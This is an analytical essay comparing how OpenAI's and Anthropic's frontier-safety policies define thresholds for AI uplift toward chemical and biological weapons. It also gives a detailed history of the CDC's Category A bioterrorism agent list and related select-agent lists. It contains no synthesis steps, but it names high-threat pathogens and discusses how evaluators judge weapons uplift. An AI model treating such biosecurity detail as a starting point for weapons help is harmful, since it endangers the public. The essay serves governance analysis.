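OpenAI uses the word "known" to separate High from Critical. It describes the relevant harm as attacks with "known reference-class threats", but it doesn't publish the reference class. Google doesn't publish its "reference scenarios" either, so outsiders can't tell from the definitions which weapons either company tests against.

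OpenAI's phrase "known chemical threats" literally includes poisons that might kill one or two people but could never kill thousands. OpenAI can't mean to include these, because its framework is about severe harm, but readers have to infer that limit from other parts of the document. Anthropic states the limit in the threshold itself by requiring catastrophic potential. This is clearer, although readers still have to decide what counts as "catastrophic", a word Anthropic says it uses in its plain meaning rather than in any legal sense.

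OpenAI's wording also leaves out a model that helps a novice create a new threat. High covers novices with known threats, and the part of Critical about new threats covers experts. This is mostly a drafting problem, because such a model would almost certainly help the same novice with a known threat too, and so would reach High. Anthropic's policy doesn't have this gap, because "non-novel" appears only in the heading and the sentence underneath covers chemical and biological weapons generally.

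Neither company says how different a variant of an existing agent must be before it no longer counts as known. The answer can determine which threshold applies, and therefore whether OpenAI may continue developing the model under its ordinary High protections.

### Making a weapon and using it

OpenAI's threshold covers only help to "create" a weapon. Anthropic's also includes "deploy", as did Amazon's and Microsoft's in 2025. OpenAI's should be easier to reach, since a model can meet it without helping anyone use the weapon.

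Anthropic's wording is broader in one respect, because it covers someone who obtains a weapon without making it, and OpenAI's does not. The "and" before "deploy" is ambiguous. It might mean that the model has to help with both obtaining the weapon and deploying it, or that a person has to accomplish both with the model's help, even if it helps with only one. Under the first reading, a model that helped somebody make a weapon they already knew how to use would not meet the threshold, although the result would be just as bad. The second reading fits the purpose of the policy much better.

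OpenAI's tests cover more than its definition of High does. They include questions seeking sensitive information across five stages, from the first idea to release, and they also check whether the model can work directly with relevant tools. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the CBRN risk category in similarly broad terms, from design and acquisition to use. Because High depends only on whether a novice could create the threat with the model's help, a model could do badly on the release stage and still reach it, and doing well on that stage alone wouldn't be enough.

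A model that is good at planning and poor at practical work can organise a project, explain the theory and suggest a sensible order of tasks, but it can't help when an experiment fails. Whether it enables a novice depends on what the novice lacks. Someone who has spent two years as a laboratory technician may need only the plan, while someone with a degree and hardly any laboratory experience will probably get stuck at the same place as before.

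OpenAI seems to expect practical help to be decisive. It describes the category as including "assistance with laboratory work", and it gives successful troubleshooting as an example for Tier 2. A model that helps only with planning would therefore probably stay in Tier 1. That model is more likely to meet Anthropic's definition, because planning can help someone obtain or deploy a weapon as well as make one.

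The choice between ratios and differences matters here too. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out. If the model guarantees a workable plan and changes nothing else, the overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1%. OpenAI's definition would equally allow an evaluator to call this doubling meaningful or to call the extra half a percentage point minor.

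### Whether such wording can bind anyone

The objection is that OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful", so if it decides that a model's help isn't meaningful, no outsider can show that it has misapplied its own rule. The safeguards requirement is also vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this standard sounds right for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't set out anything specific to High. OpenAI therefore interprets one undefined term to decide whether the rule applies and another to decide whether it has complied.

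*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that the framework requests evaluations without requiring them and that OpenAI's chief executive can approve the release of dangerous models. Part of this seems overstated, since OpenAI writes that it runs its standard set of automated tests on every covered model and requires safeguards before releasing models at High. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, and the company wrote the framework for itself. More exact wording would make a breach easier to see but wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

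Developers have two main replies, one of which is that a precise public definition could reveal dangerous information. An attacker would learn what specialists consider important from a threshold that named the agents, tasks and scores that worried a company. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results for safety, and Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting its Risk Reports. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers can see where something is missing.

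The other reply is that companies could game a precise definition. If the rule were a score of 60% on a named test, a company under pressure to launch might adjust the model until it scored 59%, or improve it in ways the test didn't measure. Even an honest company would be stuck with an outdated test. Anthropic gave this as a reason for abandoning fixed tests in October 2024. It said they could miss new risks or trigger well before the real point of concern, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

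Anthropic's experience with another threshold supports this. For automated AI research, where there is no weapons information to protect, it wrote a much more exact definition, based on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. It still had to clarify what that definition meant in April 2026 and revise it again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Still, the replies justify less vagueness than the definitions contain. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the test questions or the reference class of weapons. But the definitions could say how much training a novice has, whether saving time counts, and roughly what share of novices would have to succeed before the help was meaningful, without helping anyone make a weapon. A company that wants to launch could game a number, but it can game "meaningful" more easily, because it can decide what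 the word means after it has seen the results.

A company could also keep exact criteria private but show them to an outside reviewer. Anthropic does this with its Risk Reports. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive nearly unredacted versions and publish their opinion of both the reasoning and the redactions. However, the policy requires such a review only if the trust that helps govern Anthropic asks for one, or if a report is both heavily redacted and about a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so reaching CB-1 isn't enough by itself.

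In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of flexible wording, as long as somebody can check how the company uses the flexibility. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's new reports still depend largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

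Vague wording can make a company more or less cautious, depending on what it has to prove. If it must show that a model has reached the threshold before adding protections, unclear wording gives it a reason to wait. Protections come sooner if it must show that the model *hasn't* reached the threshold, because unclear wording makes that harder to show. OpenAI took the second approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites decisions of this kind as examples of past caution, but doesn't commit the company to deciding the same way next time.

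## The upper threshold: new weapons, automated production and help for states

In general terms, OpenAI counts a capability as Critical, its upper threshold, if it brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a new route to severe harm, with "no ready precedent". The threshold below it, High, concerns helping people make existing weapons that they could not make before.

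### Two ways to reach Critical

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new Category A agent. The second is that, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat, whether new or already regulated by law, "without human intervention".

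A model that meets either condition is Critical, even if it doesn't meet the other. For example, a model that can only produce text, leaving people to do all the physical work, is Critical if an expert could develop a highly dangerous new agent by following its advice. A model with no original ideas is also Critical if it could run an automated laboratory and produce a regulated agent there without human intervention.

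The laboratory model is an awkward fit for OpenAI's general description of Critical, because the agent it makes has plenty of precedent. The new element is production without people. In 2023 OpenAI justified this condition by the "unprecedented and massive scale of potential attacks" that automation would allow. The 2025 text keeps the condition but drops the justification, and the only risk it lists beside Critical is that the ability to create new threats would spread. The 2023 justification was a good one, because a weapons project normally needs skilled people, who are scarce and can refuse, make mistakes or tell others. If a model does their work, the number of attempts no longer depends on how many such people an attacker can find.

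OpenAI doesn't specify who would be using the model in the automated case or define "human intervention". Under a strict reading, a model that needed somebody to unpack a delivery wouldn't qualify, and hardly any model would for years. It makes more sense to ask whether a human has to contribute skill or judgement, since only that limits who could run the process. Even then, the answer depends partly on the equipment, so a better automated laboratory could change a model's rating even if the model stayed the same.

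Neither condition includes the 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses for High. The automated case hardly needs one, because it describes what the model does by itself. In the other case, the word "enable" implies a comparison, since a model hasn't enabled an expert who could have developed the same threat without it. OpenAI doesn't say whether that comparison assumes the expert has the tools of 2021 or today's.

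Tier 3 of the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats both conditions. OpenAI adds two examples that are broader than the conditions they illustrate. One is the discovery of "novel agents, pathways", with no requirement that they be highly dangerous. The other is a model that autonomously carries out everything from design and acquisition to production and deployment, whereas the condition covers only engineering and synthesis. A model that could make a regulated agent by itself, but couldn't acquire the materials or deploy the result, would presumably still count as Tier 3, because it meets the definition even though it doesn't match the example.

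### What OpenAI changed after 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 had four levels for CBRN, from Low to Critical. OpenAI called the boundaries between the top three levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. The April 2025 version kept only the top two levels and moved or removed several conditions.

| What the model can do | Level in December 2023 | Level in April 2025 |
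|---|---|---|
| Give experts better help with a known threat | Medium | None |
| Enable people with basic training to create a threat | High, for any CBRN threat | High, for known biological or chemical threats |
| Enable an expert to develop a new threat | High | None, unless the threat is highly dangerous |
| Enable anyone at all to create a known threat | Critical | No separate condition, but such a model would reach High |
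| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |
| Complete the full production cycle without human intervention | Critical, for any regulated or new CBRN threat | Critical, for regulated or new biological threats |

The biggest downgrade is for a model that lets complete beginners make a known weapon. In 2023 this was one of three ways to reach Critical. The model would now be rated High, because anything that works for people with no training should also work for people with some. The reason for the change seems to be that OpenAI's general definitions reserve Critical for new kinds of risk, while wider access to existing weapons increases an existing risk, however large the increase.

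That is simple, but it doesn't account for how many people are in each group. If, say, one adult in fifty has the basic training OpenAI describes, giving the same help to everyone multiplies the number who could try by fifty. The 2023 text had a separate level for help that reaches everyone, because it would "maximally extend accessibility". Under the 2025 text, a model that has already passed High can start helping total beginners without crossing another threshold.

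OpenAI also removed the lower step for new threats. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop even a weak new threat. OpenAI explained this as a "leading indicator" of catastrophic new threats, against which defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or absent. A model that helped experts therefore used to reach Medium and High before Critical, but now a model whose help is useful only to experts can reach Critical without first meeting a lower threshold.

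The argument for this change is that a weak new threat wouldn't cause the severe harm that the 2025 framework aims to prevent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can still call for deeper testing of a model that seems to be approaching Critical, which allows some early warning, but the group decides when to do so. In 2023 the warning was part of the definition of High, so a model that met it was rated High whether or not the group was worried.

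OpenAI's narrowing of the automated case from CBRN to biological threats is harder to explain. Nuclear and radiological weapons were dropped because OpenAI moved them to a Research Category. But chemical weapons stayed in the same category as biological ones, and a model that produced a regulated chemical weapon without human help would no longer be rated Critical on that ground, though it might still be rated High if novices could use it. OpenAI's general reason for prioritising biology may apply here too, but in 2023 it considered automating the production of any CBRN threat enough for a Critical rating.

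These gaps may matter sooner than OpenAI intended. In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not updated the framework when Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks, and a model could also be found to reach Critical for biology before the update.

### Anthropic's threshold, from states to specialists

In March 2025 Anthropic added an upper threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", according to its record of changes. Unlike CBRN-3, which concerned individuals with basic training, CBRN-4 concerned states with some money and a weapons programme, which could do far more with a model's help.

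The February 2026 rewrite replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, a threshold for "novel" chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic no longer named states in the definition and referred instead to "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The weapon also had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Three months later, Anthropic rewrote CB-2 again in version 3.3. It lists no changes to CB-2 in the other revisions since February. The wording below is from version 3.4, which was in force on 2 December 2026.

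| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Since version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What they achieve | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy an agent, end to end |
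| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | What the team could do without recruiting a world-leading specialist, for example with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The revised definition is based on a hypothetical team that is capable but lacks one specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model has reached CB-2 if it can fill that role so that the team completes the project anyway. This is much more concrete than "significantly help", because an evaluator can ask what such a specialist would contribute and whether the model contributes it too.

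Under the 2023 example, as under OpenAI's 2021 baseline for High, a gap still counts as open even after other companies have released models that could fill it.

Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its changelog. In the safety document for one of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the change as "a clarification of the intent" and expects its earlier arguments that models were below the old threshold to work for the new one as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on a site that monitors companies' terms and policies, reproduces the passage.

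Anthropic's present definition requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon than the February one, so the two don't cover the same models, though "clarification" may describe what Anthropic meant all along. A model that made an expert team three times as fast, without replacing anyone on it, could plausibly have met the February definition but doesn't meet the present one. A model that replaced the missing specialist for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 meets the present definition but didn't meet the February one, which required far greater damage.

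Anthropic's own tests show why the first change matters. In a February 2026 risk report, it described a two-day exercise in which experts in bioengineering and biosecurity discussed weapons ideas with Claude Opus 4.6. They generally found the model a "useful force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, but not a consistent source of new biological insight. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. To justify this under the February wording, it had to maintain that a force multiplier for experts was not a significant help to them, which is debatable. The same finding clearly puts the model below the threshold under the present wording, because an assistant that speeds up reading and brainstorming can't stand in for one of the world's best specialists.

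The earlier arguments mostly still apply, because a model that gives no significant help can't replace a specialist. They didn't have to address the less destructive weapons that the threshold now includes, but Anthropic's case probably holds for these too, since it rested largely on the model's lack of original ideas and not on the scale of any particular weapon. Still, as ConductAtlas points out, Anthropic made this judgement alone, and a regulator or outside reviewer might disagree.

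The two companies' upper thresholds differ on automation. If a model could produce a known and regulated biological agent with no human help, OpenAI would have to call it Critical. Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, has no condition about automation, so the same model would fall under CB-1, provided that people with basic technical backgrounds could use it. Under its policy, Anthropic would not have to protect this model any more than one that only coached those people through the work.

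### Why the actor is an expert

Both companies' thresholds for the most dangerous weapons start with help to experts rather than amateurs, because a new weapon, unlike a known one, has no record of what worked. Somebody has to judge whether an idea is sound before spending months on it, and models have been poor at this. The experts who tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic reported overconfidence, invented citations, a tendency to agree with the user, and weak judgement about which ideas were valuable and which implausible. A specialist can discard nine bad suggestions and keep the one good one, but a novice can't tell which is which, so a clever but unreliable model becomes useful to experts first.

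Defining the threshold by help to experts also makes it more cautious. A model that enabled novices to develop highly dangerous new weapons would almost certainly enable experts too, since they could follow its instructions at least as well, but help that is enough for experts might not be enough for novices. A threshold written for novices would therefore be reached later, after experts had already been able to use the model this way for some time.

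OpenAI defines "novice" but not "expert", a term that by most standards includes someone who finished a doctorate last year. In Anthropic's thought experiment, the team already has such a person and lacks someone with rarer knowledge. If OpenAI means the recent graduate, a model has to supply nearly all of that rare knowledge to reach Critical. If OpenAI also means people near the top of the field, a smaller contribution could be enough, because they would already be closer to success. The very best may be so close that a model would not enable them to do anything new. OpenAI also does not mention money, colleagues or equipment, so it is unclear whether the expert is working alone.

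In the February report, Anthropic focused on organisations, specifically "moderately well-resourced programs", and cited a US government report as credible evidence that secret programmes exist despite the international bans. It compared the model's possible role to that of a group of world-class experts helping a major project to form hypotheses and improve designs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a more recent US intelligence assessment, from 2026, that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes and that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats".

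A state or a large organisation can provide staff, laboratories and years of funding, which a model can't, so the definition can treat expertise as the one missing part. But the richest programmes may not gain the most from a model, because they may already employ several of the few hundred specialists. A state that has the money but can't recruit these specialists would gain a great deal. CBRN-4's phrase "moderately resourced" described this middle group better than the present "well-resourced" does, although Anthropic's example of a budget in the millions suggests that the intended group hasn't changed much.

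In the earlier formula for expected harm, very few actors would try, but the damage from a success would be enormous. Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced programme would have to attempt an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. It judged each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. If, purely for illustration, each step had a 10% chance given the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in a thousand. A model that doubled the chance of success in the middle step would double the total to two in a thousand. Nobody could observe that change, but it would matter very much if the harm were on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

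Anthropic said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, and called the scenario "inherently uncertain". Its first concern is experts, but it also intends to consider smaller groups and individuals once models are good enough to make the danger from large programmes plausible.

### What "novel" could mean

Neither company defines "novel," although its upper threshold depends on the word. The word might refer to an agent that has never existed, an existing agent that someone has altered, or an existing, unaltered agent used in a new way.

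An entirely new agent qualifies under any reading. An altered agent raises a question of degree, since every copy of a living thing differs a little from the last. One could count an altered agent as new once its composition differs from that of its relatives by some set amount, or if society's existing defences would no longer work against it. These two tests can disagree, because a large difference in composition may have no practical effect.

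OpenAI's reasons favour the test by effect. OpenAI worries about new threats partly because society would have few defences against them, and an altered agent that existing defences still handle doesn't raise that worry. The test is hard to apply, though, because nobody can be sure how defences would perform against an agent that doesn't exist, and a developer shouldn't make one to find out.

Whether a new use of a known agent counts depends on the wording of the threshold. OpenAI uses the term "threat vector" rather than "agent", and a route to harm can be new even when the agent is old. But its example is a new Category A agent, which suggests that the agent itself must be new. Anthropic's revised definition is also ambiguous, because the "novel development" of weapons could mean developing new weapons or developing weapons in a new way. The definition's next sentence refers to designing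 an agent, so new weapons are the likelier meaning, and an unaltered agent in a new use would probably not qualify. The February report was narrower still, as Anthropic had in mind weapons deliberately engineered to be worse than anything comparable yet seen, including natural pandemics.

This choice matters a great deal for models that help only experts. Suppose a model enables a specialist to produce a highly dangerous variant of a known agent. If the variant counts as known, the model gives expert help with a known threat and belongs in Tier 1 of OpenAI's newer framework. If it counts as novel, the model belongs in Tier 3 and is Critical.

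A broad reading of "novel" seems better. A narrow one would exclude some of the threats the companies most want to catch, merely because they resemble something in a textbook. OpenAI also requires the threat to be highly dangerous, and Anthropic requires the potential for a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. Those requirements already exclude almost all legitimate work, which answers the usual objection that a broad definition would catch ordinary research, in which scientists alter organisms all the time.

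The automated condition depends less on the word "novel", because it covers threats that are "regulated or novel". But a model that produced a known, unregulated biological threat without human help would still not literally be Critical. OpenAI also doesn't specify which country's regulations it means.

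## What the CDC's Category A list is

Category A, which OpenAI uses as a comparison in its Critical threshold, is the top group in a list that the CDC drew up in 1999 to plan for biological terrorism. The CDC's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases*, a web page archived in 2009, names six diseases in it:

- anthrax
- botulism
- plague
- smallpox
- tularemia, a bacterial infection also known as rabbit fever
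- viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, Marburg, Lassa and Machupo

The last entry is a group of diseases, so the category contains more than six agents. Not all of the agents are living things, since botulism is poisoning by a toxin that bacteria make.

The CDC calls these groups "categories", both in the first published version of the list and on the later web page. OpenAI writes "Class A", which seems to be a slip and not a reference to some other list, because the CDC doesn't appear to sort biological agents into classes anywhere.

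### How the CDC chose the agents

In 1999 Congress began an effort to prepare the public health system for biological terrorism, and the CDC led the planning. The CDC first had to decide which biological agents to prepare for, as Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002) explain in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*. Many agents make people ill, but not all of them could strain hospitals and health departments on a large scale. The armed forces had already assessed biological weapons, but their aim was to protect troops. Civilians vary much more in age and health than soldiers do, so the CDC couldn't simply adopt a military list.

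On 3 and 4 June 1999, specialists in infectious disease and public health met with officials from health, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. They reviewed five existing lists of dangerous agents, including one the US government used to regulate laboratories and one for export controls. Participants with security clearance also reviewed intelligence about suspected threats. The group then chose the agents it thought most dangerous to civilians, based on what Rotz and colleagues call "subjective assessments" under four headings.

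CDC staff looked for objective indicators only after the meeting. They gave each agent a number of plus signs under each heading and used these ratings to sort the agents into categories. This made the process easier to check and repeat, which was one of the CDC's aims, but the result still depended partly on the experts' opinions because the experts had already chosen which agents to rate.

The CDC published the three categories on 21 April 2000 in *Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, a summary of its strategic plan. Rotz and colleagues described the method in the CDC's journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in February 2002.

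### The four criteria

*Public health impact* is how ill an agent makes people and how many it kills. According to *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents*, the appendix to the 2002 article, the staff gave an agent two pluses for illness if most patients would need hospital care, and one if doctors could treat many of them as outpatients. They scored deaths by the share of people expected to die without treatment: one plus for up to about 20%, two for 21% to 49%, and three for anything higher.

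*Potential for spread* covers both whether an agent could reach a large population and whether the disease then passes from person to person. An agent doesn't have to be contagious to be in Category A; anthrax and botulism both scored zero for spread between people.

*Public fear and disruption* is the hardest of the four criteria to measure. The CDC staff did it by counting headlines in a database of about 233 newspapers and 70 radio and television sources for the year up to 1 June 1999. An agent that appeared in fewer than five headlines got no pluses, and one that appeared in more than 45 got three. The count measures news coverage of a disease, which is only a rough guide to how people would behave in an outbreak. It also covers only one year, which ended two years before the anthrax attacks of 2001.

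An agent could get up to three pluses for *need for special preparation*: one if the country would have to stockpile medicines for it, one if health departments would need better surveillance and education, and one if laboratories would need faster ways to diagnose it.

Leaving aside potential for spread, these were the ratings for the six Category A diseases and two from Category B:

| Disease | Illness | Deaths | Public attention | Special preparation | Category |
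|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | ++ | +++ | +++ | +++ | A |
| Botulism | ++ | +++ | ++ | +++ | A |
| Plague | ++ | +++ | ++ | +++ | A |
| Smallpox | + | ++ | +++ | +++ | A |
| Tularemia | ++ | ++ | + | +++ | A |
| Viral hemorrhagic fevers | ++ | +++ | +++ | ++ | A |
| Glanders | ++ | +++ | 0 | ++ | B |
| Cholera | + | + | +++ | + | B |

Category A reflects public attention and the need for special preparation as well as deadliness. Glanders, a disease mainly of horses, is rated higher for deaths than smallpox or tularemia, but it is in Category B because it had almost no news coverage and needed less special preparation. Cholera was in the news as much as anthrax, but it is not in Category A because it kills far fewer of the people who catch it.

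### From ratings to categories

Rotz and colleagues describe the last step only as an "overall evaluation" of the ratings and don't give a formula. Counting the plus signs in their full table would have produced the same division, because every disease in Category A has at least ten and none in Category B has more than nine.

If the ratings are added up, a single news story could have closed the gap between the lowest disease in Category A and the highest in Category B, because an agent with 21 headlines got one more plus than an agent with 20. The CDC may not have added the ratings up. But however it combined them, an agent near the boundary could have ended up on the other side for reasons unrelated to its biology.

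The published definitions make the categories look tidier than they are. In the 2000 report, the CDC describes Category A agents as ones that spread easily, cause high mortality, might cause panic *and* require special action. Category B agents spread moderately easily, cause moderate illness and few deaths, and need specific improvements in diagnosis and surveillance. Read strictly, these definitions exclude some agents on the list. Tularemia, in Category A, got only one plus for public attention, and glanders, in Category B, has the highest possible rating for deaths. Rotz and colleagues word the definitions more carefully. They write that Category A agents have a moderate to high potential for spread *or* are well enough known to cause mass fear, and that Category B agents "generally" cause less illness and death. The definitions are best read as descriptions of a typical member, not as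 tests that every agent must pass.

Category C contains emerging diseases, such as those caused by Nipah virus and hantaviruses, that the CDC did not consider a high risk at the time but thought could become one as science advanced. An agent can be in Category C because it is less dangerous than those in Category B or because scientists don't yet know enough about it, so the three categories don't form a single scale of severity.

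### What the list was for

The categories were meant to guide spending and effort. In the April 2000 report, written with a CDC working group, Khan, Levitt and Sage (2000) wanted preparations to focus on the agents that could most harm the country's health and security. The CDC planned to maintain a national stockpile of medicines, build a network connecting local clinical laboratories to specialist ones, and work with emergency departments and poison control centres to notice unusual illnesses sooner. In a summary of its bioterrorism programme from about the same time, the CDC listed identifying the most important agents among its main achievements, alongside the laboratory network and the stockpile.

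The CDC gave Category A agents priority in all these preparations. For Category B, it planned to fix specific weaknesses, such as poor awareness among doctors or a lack of diagnostic tests. It didn't plan specific measures for most Category C agents, and relied on general improvements in detecting unexplained illness.

Because the list was a planning tool, an agent's place in Category A reflects both the harm it could do and how much preparation the country still needed when the CDC assessed it. Rotz and colleagues expected, for example, that smallpox's rating for special preparation would fall once the United States had enough vaccine and better diagnostic tests, and that its overall rating would fall as a result. The virus would still be just as dangerous to someone who hadn't been vaccinated.

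The experts considered genetically engineered agents in 1999 but left them out, because nobody could predict what such agents would be like and therefore what to stockpile or test for. The CDC warned in the 2000 report that terrorists might use new or engineered organisms that were not on the list. Category A therefore lists only agents that were already known in 1999, in their ordinary forms.

The ratings also leave out likelihood, because the experts had no information about whether attackers would prefer one agent to another. Rotz and colleagues thought that small biological attacks might well be more likely than large ones, and that attacks with explosives and firearms were more likely than either. The categories reflect how bad the consequences would be if someone used an agent against a large population. That is a reasonable basis for planning a stockpile, but Category A is not a forecast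 of which attacks are likely.

### Whether the list is still current

In 2000 the CDC wrote that its lists would have to change as new information became available, and that each state should adapt them to local conditions. Rotz and colleagues added in 2002 that the categories "should not be considered definitive" and that the CDC would keep evaluating old and new agents by a similar process.

Category A has hardly changed since. The 2000 version and the 2009 web page list the same six diseases, with small differences in which hemorrhagic fevers they name. The other categories changed more. By 2009, Category B had gained melioidosis, psittacosis and typhus, and Category C had shrunk from six named entries to a general reference to emerging diseases, with two examples. The CDC's *General Fact Sheets on Specific Bioterrorism Agents* (2018) still directed readers to the agency's page on bioterrorism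 agents. *Bioterrorism* (2021), an article in *American Family Physician*, reports that the CDC's Category A still contained the same six diseases in October of that year.

No later revision of Category A appears to have been published by early December 2026. Doctors and researchers still use the list as a shared reference, but the ratings behind it date from around 1999, and some of the conditions they describe have changed. For instance, the United States now has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, a change that Rotz and colleagues thought would lower the disease's rating. Smallpox would probably still stay in Category A, because its ratings on the other criteria are high.

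### Lists that are easy to confuse with it

Several other official lists name many of the same agents. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, compared three American lists and found that they have similar contents but different purposes. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps another list.

| List | Who keeps it | What it is for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories A, B and C | CDC | Setting priorities for public health preparedness | None |
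| Select agents and toxins, including Tier 1 | CDC and the US Department of Agriculture | Controlling who may possess, use and transfer dangerous agents | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties |
| NIAID priority pathogens | National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US research agency | Directing research and funding for biodefence | None |
| WHO priority pathogens | WHO | Directing research on diseases that could cause epidemics | None |

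The select agent list is the easiest to mistake for Category A, because the CDC helps to run both. Category A places no legal requirements on anyone, but a laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must register with the government and accept inspections, and its staff must pass an FBI security assessment. Congress first required such a list in 1996 and extended the controls after the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. The list now has 63 entries, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), and 230 organisations were registered to hold at least one of them in 2024.

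Tier 1 is the part of that list with the strictest security rules. The government created it in 2012 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Its definition is very similar to Category A's, and the two overlap a great deal. The agents of anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and tularemia are all in Tier 1, and so are the Ebola and Marburg viruses. But the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* puts the Lassa and Machupo viruses, which are in the CDC's Category A, outside Tier 1. Tier 1 also includes glanders, which the CDC puts in Category B, and Nipah virus, which it puts in Category C. The livestock disease foot-and-mouth is in Tier 1 too, because an outbreak could do so much economic damage.

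The government also reviews the select agent list at least every two years. The latest revision found for this report, which the programme announced in *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), took effect on 16 January 2025. It removed five agents, including three of the bacteria that cause brucellosis, and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. Brucellosis is still in the CDC's Category B and Nipah in its Category C, because the two lists change independently.

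"Category A" alone is ambiguous because NIAID adopted the CDC's category letters for its own list. NIAID wanted to decide which research to fund, so it included more agents. The Federation of American Scientists compared the CDC's list with a version of NIAID's that is now many years old. In that version, NIAID's Category A contains every agent in the CDC's Category A and adds others, such as dengue and hantaviruses. The CDC puts hantaviruses in Category C and doesn't list dengue.

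The WHO's list is about natural epidemics more than deliberate attacks. The WHO uses it to direct research towards diseases that could cause an international emergency and for which vaccines or treatments are missing or inadequate, whether or not anyone would use those diseases as weapons. Ebola and Lassa are on both this list and the Category A list. The WHO also has a separate list of priority bacteria, which concerns antibiotic resistance.

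## Why an AI threshold is compared with Category A, and whether the comparison holds

OpenAI explains its comparison with Category A in one sentence. It says that if the ability to create a new threat as severe as a Category A agent became widespread, it "could cause millions of deaths and significantly disrupt public life", with few defences available to society. It describes that severity as "high mortality, ease of transmission". It doesn't explain why it chose this list, or how closely a new agent would have to resemble the ones on it.

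The threshold introduces the comparison with "e.g.", so Category A is only an example of how dangerous a new threat has to be. A model could reach Critical by helping an expert develop something highly dangerous that was nothing like a Category A agent. The explanatory sentence uses "i.e.", which implies that high mortality and ease of transmission alone put an agent in Category A, but the CDC also considered public fear and the need for special preparation.

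The comparison has hardly changed since December 2023, when OpenAI described a threat "on the scale of" a Category A agent. In 2025 OpenAI changed the wording to "of the severity of" and added the remark about few defences. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats the comparison in its definition of Tier 3, without the explanation. OpenAI wrote "Class A" instead of "Category A" in all three documents, and an error that lasts two and a half years suggests that the comparison gets little scrutiny inside the company. But OpenAI does not always use the comparison, and its September 2026 safety document for GPT-6 Astra summarises this part of the Critical threshold without it, as helping an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector".

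Any fuller argument for the comparison is therefore a reconstruction. A plausible one goes like this:

1. OpenAI should reserve its highest level for the gravest harm.
2. Category A agents can do harm of that gravity.
3. The criteria that put those agents in Category A also work for a new agent.
4. Existing vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures would give little protection against a new agent.
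5. Therefore, a model that enables an expert to develop a new agent comparable to those in Category A belongs at the highest level.

OpenAI more or less states that Category A agents are this dangerous and that there would be few defences against a new one. It doesn't state the rest, but the comparison makes little sense without it.

### Reserving the highest level for the gravest harm

The practical reason for a very high bar is that a Critical rating can halt a model's development, even if people would use the model almost entirely for things unrelated to biology. If every new but minor danger did this, OpenAI would either stop constantly or start looking for ways around its own rule. The company reasons similarly about severe harm in general, which it defines as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It explains in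 a footnote that it set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The comparison with Category A raises the bar again, from thousands of deaths to millions.

But the severity of the harm alone doesn't make a model Critical. Someone with basic training who made an agent already in Category A might kill as many people as an expert who made a new one, yet OpenAI would rate the model that helped the less trained person High, because the agent is known. The premise therefore has to be that OpenAI reserves Critical for the most severe *new* harm. Even this narrower premise doesn't fit the condition about automated production, which applies to any regulated or new biological threat, however few people it could kill.

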